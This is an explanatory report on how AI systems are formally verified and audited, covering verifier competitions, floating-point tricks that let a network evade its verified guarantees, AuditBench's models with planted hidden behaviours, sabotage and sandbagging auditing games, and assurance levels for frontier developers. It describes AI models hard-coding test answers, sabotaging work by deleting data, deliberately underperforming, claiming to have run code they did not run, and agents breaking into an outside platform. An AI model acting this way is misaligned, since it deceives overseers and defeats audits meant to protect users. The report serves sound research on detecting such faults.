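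The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. Llama-2-70B, the language model in Lim and Yong's experiment, has about 500 times as many parameters. Language models are harder to verify both because of their size and because their architecture, the transformer, is harder to bound than a network of ReLUs. The competition includes two transformer image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 claims about them.

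### Certified accuracy

VNN-COMP uses verifiers' verdicts to rank the tools, but the same verdicts can be used to calculate a network's certified accuracy. This is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for two networks that classify small photographs. Each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could spend up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images.

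| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Extra width | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher, but some of the unknown cases may also be robust. The true share of robust images is between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent for the standard network and between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust, although the standard one is certainly easier to verify. Anyone who publishes a certified accuracy should therefore publish the share of unknown cases next to it.

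### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs. In 2023 a tool called Marabou reported a proof for every problem in the competition's transformer set. No other tool had found a counterexample to contradict this, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of how Marabou used an outside solver.

The set still cannot expose such errors because its designers removed most of the cases with counterexamples. In 2026 a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems and received full points, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT's claims may be correct, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and the rules provide no way to check the claims (at most 77) that no other tool could prove.

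In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by training networks to have known counterexamples, which test a verifier the way seeded faults test an audit. For each counterexample, they chose an input near the edge of the permitted range and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they trained the network to correctly classify the other inputs that an automated attack tried. They then discarded every counterexample that stronger attacks could find, which left 206 of the 260 they had planted in 26 small networks.

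All 206 of these problems have a counterexample, so any proof that one has none must be false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each produced ten such proofs in one of their two modes, and the 2023 version of Marabou produced 29. The 2024 version of Marabou and PyRAT produced none, but neither could handle the transformers. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a software library that both use, which contained a wrong assumption about layers that average neighbouring values. Agreement between verifiers that share code is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases.

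VNN-COMP now includes a set of 60 problems of this kind. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the set and α,β-CROWN gave one, even though the α,β-CROWN team had proposed the set.

### Proofs in exact arithmetic and real computers

A sound verifier can still prove something false about the network that a company runs, because most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while real computers round. If a computer using a common 64-bit format adds 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracts 2⁵³, the result can be 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, the result is 1. As in the re-execution checks, the order of operations varies between machines and between runs.

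*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that rounding could invalidate verifiers' guarantees, and presented a method for constructing images that exploit rounding errors. Szász and colleagues later built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but change their behaviour when they detect a particular order or precision of calculation. A sum like the one above can trigger this change. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

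An honest developer is unlikely to build such a switch by accident. The attack matters when the network's supplier wants to deceive the auditor and knows which machines will run the network. One remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding errors and allows proofs about the deployed network.

Rounding also complicates scoring. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine and not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from one tool, SobolBox, from 55 to 437 because more counterexamples contradicted its claimed proofs. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose output misses by up to one ten-thousandth earns full points but does not count against another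 tool's proof, so two tools can give opposite answers and both receive full points.

### Guarantees for whole systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) applies the idea of proof to an AI system and its surroundings. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that has three components. The world model describes the environment and how the system could affect it. The safety specification states the property the system should satisfy. The verifier provides assurance that the system meets the specification, to the extent that the world model is accurate. The paper grades the options for each component on a separate scale, so two systems can both have guarantees that differ greatly in strength.

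Each component varies widely across the problems and tools in VNN-COMP. The ACAS Xu properties have no world model, so they cover only the network's advice, not whether the aircraft collide. Another set of problems, about a controller for a small drone, includes a model of how the drone moves. That model is itself a small neural network trained to approximate the real motion, so if it is inaccurate, a valid proof may not hold for the real drone.

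The verifiers also differ in the strength of their guarantees. SobolBox reports that some properties hold after sampling many inputs, a method its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A sound proof is stronger than either, and a proof that an outsider can check without trusting the tool is stronger still.

The three grades should not be averaged, because a perfect proof adds nothing if the world model omits the accident people fear. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a world model that covers all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. This is hard to achieve for a system that acts in the open world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still describes agents that learn formally analysable world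 models as a vision, although it cites early work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error.

### The specification problem

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows how to state the most important harms formally, which also limits proofs of accountability. A verifier needs an exact set *S* of acceptable outputs, and there is no such set for "advice that does not endanger the patient".

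VNN-COMP includes sentence classifiers, some of which are meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. For each question, the designers generated variants with the same meaning and used a language model to turn every variant into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these points and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside it. Across this set, which also covers medical questions, α,β-CROWN proved 418 claims and refuted 662.

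Neither verdict directly shows whether the system is safe. A new wording of the question may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A counterexample inside the box may not match any sentence a person could write. The proof also covers only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produces the numbers or the chatbot that answers the user.

Proponents can reply that a guarantee does not require a complete theory of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ties each guarantee to a chosen specification, and the world model needs only enough detail for that specification and the system's use. Engineers can therefore start with narrow properties and add others later. This argument is convincing in fields that had exact limits before AI arrived. For example, one set of problems in VNN-COMP involves checking whether a network that plans the flow of electricity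 keeps power lines within thermal limits that engineers had already defined.

For chatbots and agents, the value of proving narrow properties depends on how much of the harm comes from violating them. A company could estimate this by counting how many of its last 100 incidents violated at least one of its formal specifications. If only 15 did, proving that the system met every specification would have prevented at most 15 incidents.

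## How often an audit finds a fault that is there

Many harms have no formal specification, so auditors have to look for them by testing a system and judging what it does. Auditors can miss faults this way, so a report of no faults is informative only if the auditor would probably have found a fault had there been one.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 1,000 companies each submit an agent for audit, and 100 of the agents have a serious fault. If the audit detects 58 per cent of the faulty agents and never raises a false alarm, it misses 42 of them and correctly clears the other 900 agents. It therefore produces 942 clean reports, 42 of them for faulty agents. A clean report lowers the chance that an agent has a serious fault only from 10 per cent to 42/942, or about 4.5 per cent.

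More generally, let *p* be the chance of a fault before the audit, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. The chance of a fault after a clean report is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

An audit without false alarms needs a detection rate of about 91 per cent for a clean report to lower the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. False alarms make both verdicts less informative. If the audit above also flagged half of the faultless agents, a clean report would leave an 8.5 per cent chance of a fault, and only 11 per cent of the flagged agents would be faulty.

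A second audit helps if it misses faults independently of the first. Two independent clean audits would lower the chance of a fault to 1.9 per cent. But auditors who use the same tool tend to miss the same faults. If the tool always finds some kinds of fault and never finds the others, repeating the audit with it gives no new information.

### Zero failures in *n* trials

Auditors can also estimate how often a system fails. If it fails in a share *f* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives

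*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An auditor who sees no failure in 300 trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

A small bound can still allow a lot of harm. If the agent in the email case passes 3,000 trials without disclosing anything confidential, its failure rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. If it sends 100,000 emails a month, it could still make 100 disclosures in that month.

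The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will meet, and that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor recognises only 58 per cent of failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 5.2/*n*. The sampling assumption is harder to satisfy. An agent that leaks data only when a customer mentions a lawsuit may pass any number of trials that don't include such a customer.

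### AuditBench

Measuring how often an audit finds a fault requires systems with known faults. Most safety benchmarks test models without checking how well the testing works. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and argues that researchers must benchmark auditing tools too. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) benchmarked auditing tools in *AuditBench*, using 56 models that each have one of 14 deliberately planted faults.

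Some of the faults, such as constant flattery, show up in many ordinary answers. Others appear only in particular contexts. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that was given its fault by training on either example conversations that show the behaviour or documents that describe it. Within each of these two groups, some models resist admitting to the behaviour more strongly than others.

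The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 configurations, and it had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language model then judged whether any of the ten was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, for 896 attempts per configuration and 11,648 in total.

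The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with plain chat and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool uses a second model to write up to 100 varied openings, has the audited model continue each one as raw text outside the usual chat format, and returns all the results. Letting the agent request such continuations without the second model made no difference.

Success depended at least as much on how the researchers had inserted the fault as on the tool. The table shows how likely a fault would still be after a clean report if the success rates were detection rates, assuming a 10 per cent chance of a fault before the audit and no false alarms.

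| Tool | Models | Success rate | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tools | Hardest type (trained on conversations) | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Plain chat | All | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Average of all tools | Easiest type (trained on documents) | 51.3% | 5.1% |
| Best tool | All | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Best tool | Easiest type (trained on documents) | 86.6% | 1.5% |

On the hardest type, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which type most resembles a future model whose fault nobody planted. They suspect all their models may be easier to audit than such a model, because training on a single narrow behaviour leaves recognisable traces.

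The success rates are not quite detection rates. All 56 models are faulty, so AuditBench cannot give a false-alarm rate. The agent also never had to decide whether a model had a fault, since it would have had to submit ten guesses even for a faultless one. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier, because an agent could list common faults, such as flattery, without investigating and might happen to include the right one.

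Seeding a fault can also fail, in which case an audit that doesn't find it has made no error. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each of their Llama models showed its behaviour more than the original did. They also released smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, choosing them by preregistered criteria for how clearly each model showed its behaviour compared with the original. Anyone calculating a detection rate from these models should first confirm that the faults are present.

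### Good tools and unsuccessful investigators

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools on their own, by checking whether their output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent.

In two thirds of the runs that offered simple text completion, the agent never requested a completion. It used other tools badly. For example, when it could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

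Tools could also distract the agent. One supplied summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. With these summaries, the agent identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using plain chat. But its success with models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them went on to test ideas taken from Petri. Another tool changed a model's internal values to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

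Good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that gives the expected answers only for the known test cases. A tool that labels patterns in the model's internal values pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was close to the truth. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

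A detection rate therefore applies to a whole audit, including the investigator, the tools and the time allowed. A company that advertises its auditor's tools has not shown how often the auditor finds faults when using them.

### Human auditors and faultless models

In a similar audit by Marks and colleagues in 2025, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored it during training. That result is compatible with any success rate from about 19 to 99 per cent. All four teams examined the same model, so the result is little evidence of how well people would find other faults, and nobody can repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer.

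To measure false alarms, researchers have to include models without the fault and not tell the auditors which ones they are. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran such a test at Anthropic on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three of these to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but had not trained them to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model.

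On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report on the other two did not. Their average scores also looked like those of the benign models. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. An audit that publishes only averages could leave out the same kind of evidence.

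Five models are too few to establish either rate. An audit that detects only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about once in twenty attempts, and one that wrongly flags 78 per cent of benign models would clear two out of two about as often.

The result was very different when one team tried to mislead the other. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. A red team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones with distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. After up to 160 person-hours, a blue team had classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. After another 80 person-hours, this time with permission to train the models, it classified two of the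 five correctly.

Taylor and colleagues warn that they tested too few models to estimate detection rates, but their experiment shows why such tests need to include benign models. If the first phase had included only its two faulty models, the blue team would have appeared to detect half the faults, and nobody would have known that it also flagged every benign model.

With a real model, nobody knows in advance which faults an audit should find, but a second auditor can show that the first missed some. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic overall but doubted that the company's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, and thought the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Such a review does not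 measure what share of the faults the first audit missed.

### Whether black-box access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a system will miss too much. With white-box access, which lets them inspect and modify the model's internals, auditors can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. They can train the model further to see whether dangerous abilities reappear. They can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor might worry that a chatbot adjusts its answers to users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal values whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against the fault than any number of even-handed answers.

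Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data and the company's own test results. These help an auditor decide where to look, and may show that the company knew about a problem. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The rule of three is consistent with this, since it assumes random sampling and even then gives only an upper bound on the failure rate.

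*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that queries show how the system behaves and carry less risk than deeper access. It does not settle when auditors need more access.

AuditBench seems to contradict Casper and colleagues, because its three most successful tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest type of model, but even there the best black-box tools did better. On the models that most strongly resist admitting their behaviour, white-box tools did slightly worse on average than plain chat.

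The two positions are compatible, because Casper and colleagues describe what access makes possible, while AuditBench measures what one agent achieved with particular tools. An auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box tool. The white-box tools did poorly because a fairly small model used them badly or because the tools were immature, so the results are not a reason for auditors to do without access to the weights.

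Better white-box tools may also change the ranking. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steer a model towards honesty by changing its activations only where they look dishonest. They report that this doubled the rate of discovering hidden behaviours on AuditBench, where the simpler honesty tool had made the agent perform worse.

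"Black-box" also covers very different kinds of access. The best tool in AuditBench needs the model to continue raw text, which chat services do not normally allow. An auditor with only chat access would have to use methods like those that succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

Auditors who can train a model can find faults that prompting misses. Kane and colleagues built five models with hidden behaviours and five matching models without them. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the two groups. They then trained each model briefly on examples of the bad behaviour, allowing only a small share of its parameters to change. When that share was 5 per cent, all five faulty models learned the behaviour more readily than the matching models, apparently because they already had it.

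The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. When training could change only 5 per cent of the trainable parameters, it reached 64 per cent of the score that unrestricted training gave for this behaviour, but 0 per cent for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs. However, the auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. A company could offer this kind of training through an online service without releasing the weights.

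Schemes that grade audits by access should therefore also cover what the auditor did with that access. Casper and colleagues similarly ask auditors to disclose both their access and their methods.

### When the audit contains the error

Audits are software, and a programming error can produce a convincing but wrong result. The automatic check that marks a benchmark answer as correct is a small audit, and it can pass bad work. *TestJack* (2026) describes a tool that re-examined 4,487 programming attempts that benchmarks had marked as successful. It refuted 1,545 (34.4 per cent), each with a test that the reference solution passed and the attempt failed. This correction lowered the success rate over all 8,862 attempts from 50.6 to 33.2 per cent.

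Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented the errors they met while auditing five safety benchmarks on two models. They wanted to know whether the scores respond to meaning or to superficial details. They therefore edited the questions in ways that should matter, such as reversing the correct answer, and in ways that should not, such as changing the format or wording. They then calculated

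*R* = Δ_meaning / max(Δ_format, Δ_wording, 0.01)

where each Δ is the average size of the change in score. A high *R* suggests that a benchmark responds mainly to meaning. The 0.01 prevents division by zero.

One error affected ToxiGen, a benchmark for recognising toxic text. The scoring program searched for two possible answers among the model's 50 most probable next tokens. On most questions it found neither, so it chose the same default. Changes in format and wording then had no effect on the score, while reversing the correct answer changed it by 0.2. The formula gives *R* = 0.2/0.01 = 20, which looks like an excellent result, although most of the program's choices did not depend on the model's output. Li and colleagues had introduced this error while repairing an earlier one, and noticed it only when they inspected the probabilities.

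Other errors were just as hard to see in the final numbers:

- The program made format changes in a field that the scorer never read, so every "changed" question on two benchmarks was identical to the original.
- A program that extracted answers from one model's text could read only 44 per cent of them and marked the rest wrong.
- A model scored 99 per cent on a test of social stereotypes, which looked like near-perfect fairness, but the program had counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice.
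- One data set always listed correct answers first, so a scorer that favoured the first option produced a perfect score.

A result can be ambiguous even when the software is correct. On BBQ, a test of social bias, one model's score did not change when the researchers swapped the demographic groups in the questions. This could mean that the model is fair or that the benchmark is not working. The model scored 34 per cent on questions with three options, which is close to guessing, and *R* does not show which explanation is right.

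Li and colleagues propose six checks before anyone relies on such an audit, including confirming that the edits reach the scorer and writing a test for every repair. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could pass all six, because the researchers had not yet fully implemented two of the checks. Their study covers only their own software, so it shows that these errors can happen, not how common they are. They ask auditors to publish a record of every error they find, including what the wrong number looked like and how much the repair changed it.

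When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned their first set of transcripts, they found that some models were adding invented user replies to their own answers. In the worst case, this happened in 66.3 per cent of responses. A mistake in the training data had caused it, so they corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

Automated tools can help find errors in benchmarks, but they miss some. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) measured how many known flaws language models could find in a benchmark called BIXBench. Gemini 3.0 Flash exactly identified 45.8 per cent of them, and five models together found 83.3 per cent. Combining the models' findings raises the detection rate, but it also combines their false alarms, which this measure does not count.

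### Election audits with a risk limit

Risk-limiting election audits guarantee a minimum chance of correcting a wrong result. Officials compare the reported result with a random sample of paper ballots, and keep sampling until the evidence for that result is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm the reported winner if that candidate actually lost. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, the audit corrects a wrong result at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever caused the error.

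Suppose officials report that Alice beat Bob by 60 per cent to 40. The auditors start with the number 1 and draw ballots at random. For each vote for Alice, they multiply the number by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and for each vote for Bob, by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the number reaches 20, they confirm the result. If they give up before then, they must count all the ballots by hand.

If Alice and Bob really tied, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the number by 1.2 or 0.8, so on average the number does not grow. A positive number that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If Bob won, the chance is smaller still. The risk limit is therefore 5 per cent.

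If the report is correct, the audit can be quick. A sample of 150 ballots with 90 votes for Alice and 60 for Bob gives

1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5

which is enough to confirm the result, whether the election had ten thousand voters or ten million. A closer election needs more ballots. If Alice's reported share is 52 per cent, a sample that matches the report must contain about 3,700.

The guarantee depends on a trustworthy paper trail. Voters mark or check the ballots and officials keep them safe, so the evidence does not depend on the machine that counted the votes. An AI auditor, however, often works from logs written by the audited company's own software. A model's future behaviour also has no complete set of records to sample from and no equivalent of a full hand count.

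Election auditors also agree that an outcome is wrong if the reported winner did not get the most votes. AI auditors have no agreed definition of a safe model. Two of them could read the same conversation and disagree about whether it shows a fault, and no sampling rule can resolve that disagreement.

A company could meet both conditions for narrower claims about the past. Suppose it claims that no more than 1 per cent of the emails its agent sent last month lacked a manager's approval. An independent mail gateway recorded every email, and a separate server recorded every approval. An auditor draws 300 emails at random and accepts the claim if all of them have approvals. Otherwise, the auditor checks the whole month. If the claim is false, the chance of accepting it is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent, so this audit has a risk limit of 5 per cent.

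## Levels of assurance for audits

Some auditors and researchers want every AI audit to carry an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence its conclusion deserves. The grade applies to the audit, not to the system being audited. They want it because audits with the same conclusion can differ in reliability, and most AI audits have no number to express this, as an election audit can with a risk limit. For example, two auditors might both report that they found no serious problem, but if one spent three weeks testing a company's model and the other spent three years inside the company, the second report deserves more confidence.

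### Limited and reasonable assurance

The idea of assurance levels comes from financial auditing. To give limited assurance on a company's accounts, an accountant mainly questions managers and looks for figures that do not fit together. The accountant then gives a negative conclusion, that they noticed nothing to suggest the accounts are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, which means high confidence but not certainty, the accountant also tests the evidence directly, for example by counting stock, tracing a sample of invoices and asking banks to confirm balances. The accountant then gives a positive conclusion, that in their opinion the accounts are fair in all material respects.

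Neither kind of assurance means the company is doing well. An auditor can be highly confident that a company's accounts are wrong, or that an AI developer's safeguards are poor.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A proposal published in January 2026 adapts this idea to developers of frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its cost estimates are very uncertain, and its forecasts for the upper two levels depend on large investments starting soon.

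| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | Forecast readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; written statements by the company | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the inside of key systems; samples of logs; computing records; safety documents; staff in several departments | About $1 million or more | Early to mid 2026 |
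| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, a single organisation or small team runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, tries to get round the safeguards and interviews a few key employees. The auditors can find abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures of the safeguards and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They take most of the company's statements on trust, so they cannot detect deliberate concealment or a policy that staff ignore in practice. They might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing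 produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, look for sandbagging and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can find carelessness, cherry-picked results and, in the areas they examine, gaps between policy and practice. They cannot detect sophisticated fraud or problems outside their sample. They typically report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. In the proposal, accredited organisations would do this work under stricter independence rules.

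At AAL-3, several accredited auditors stay for years and review major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the company pays them, and an oversight body can inspect their work. They should detect most concealment, but they have to assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. Several teams with no shared dependencies check hardware attestations, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, test the verification system by attacking it, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. These measures are meant to catch a well-funded opponent who is cheating, for example by secretly removing a model's safeguards. Governments would probably have to take part. The remaining risks are entirely new methods of evasion and undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography.

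The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible.

### Judging a company by one of its parts

The levels are meant for whole companies, because an audit can be right about one system and still mislead people about its developer. The proposal calls this an abstraction error, and describes four ways to make one:

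- The auditor examines a well-controlled public chatbot, while employees use a riskier internal model.
- The company changes the system after the audit, for example by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter.
- Each component is safe by itself, but an agent that chains them together is not.
- The public service is secure, but the model's weights are on a poorly protected server, from which a thief could take them and run them without safeguards.

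In the email case, an auditor who tested the agent with its filter on might have found no disclosures. That finding would have been correct, but it would have stopped being useful once the manager switched the filter off.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident at OpenAI to argue for wider audits. During internal testing, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this because the incident arose much earlier in development. This is a good reason to begin audits before release, but it does not show that an auditor inside OpenAI would have foreseen the attack. Apollo also stood to gain from wider audits because it was preparing to do this kind of work.

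### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that it carried out no undisclosed training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations last year.

At AAL-1, an auditor could report only that the company had made the claim in writing. Anyone relying on the report must assume that the company is honest and knows about all its training runs.

An AAL-2 auditor could compare the company's list of runs with its computing records and a sample of its logs. If they match, the auditor can say that the evidence examined is consistent with the claim. Readers no longer have to take the company's statement entirely on trust, but they must still assume that the sample is representative and the records are genuine and complete, since a company that kept a run out of its records would pass.

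AAL-3 adds compute accounting, in which auditors compare everything the company's chips could have done with what they are known to have done. If the company has 100,000 chips, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, their capacity over a year of 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds is

10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ = 3.15 × 10²⁷ operations

If the auditors can account for 97 per cent of the chips' operations, the remaining 9.5 × 10²⁵ are too few for a hidden run above the threshold. The auditors can then state that no such run took place on these chips, which they could not do at 95 per cent. For a company with a million chips, they would have to account for about 99.7 per cent, so the same claim becomes harder to check as companies grow. At this level, the auditors need not assume that the company's own records are complete, but they must know about every chip, including rented ones, and their monitors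 must report correctly.

AAL-4 is designed to remove those assumptions too. Inspectors look for unlisted chips, whistleblowers have a financial reason to report them, and hardware tests show whether someone has tampered with the monitors. The auditors could then support the claim even if they suspected the company of cheating.

### Whether the forecast for AAL-2 held

Under the proposal's timeline, AAL-2 would be ready by early to mid 2026, provided that auditors had standard methods and companies had ways to protect their trade secrets. The known independent reviews from around that time relied heavily on material from the audited company. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about the February 2026 risk report, used evidence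 that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. These reviews used more private information than AAL-1 requires, but did not include the months of direct testing that AAL-2 involves.

Anthropic granted deeper access in the autumn. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. This arrangement resembles the access required for AAL-2, but the exclusions rule out AAL-3, under which auditors can examine anything.

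OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, Apollo, will place six people in the company for four months, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the projects but argued they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

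Auditors therefore gained AAL-2 access at these two companies a few months later than forecast. However, the forecast was about when audits would be possible, which may have been before companies agreed to them. It is less clear that the other conditions have been met. In January 2026, the proposal still recommended creating an accreditation programme for auditors. Trade secret protection was still in dispute in October, when Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

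In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could not discuss. But readers of the redacted report have to trust METR's judgement, and an AAL doesn't measure how far they should, because it describes the confidence of an auditor who has seen everything.

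Finding qualified auditors seems to be a bigger obstacle than cost. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* explains that even AVERI, a think tank that promotes audits of frontier AI, does not aim to be the auditor, though it plans some pilots. One AAL-2 audit for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost about $6 million or more in total, while METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly for risk assessments. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

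### One rank for several qualities

An AAL combines access, time, methods and independence, which do not always improve together. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, a role in which outsiders would have access comparable to an employee's. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two firms already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties. If Accenture received the full access, its audit might meet some of AAL-3's access requirements but fail the requirement that someone other than Anthropic pay.

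The levels give no exact rule for such cases. Suppose an auditor scores audits from 1 to 4 on each quality:

| | Access | Time | Methods | Independence | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Audit B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

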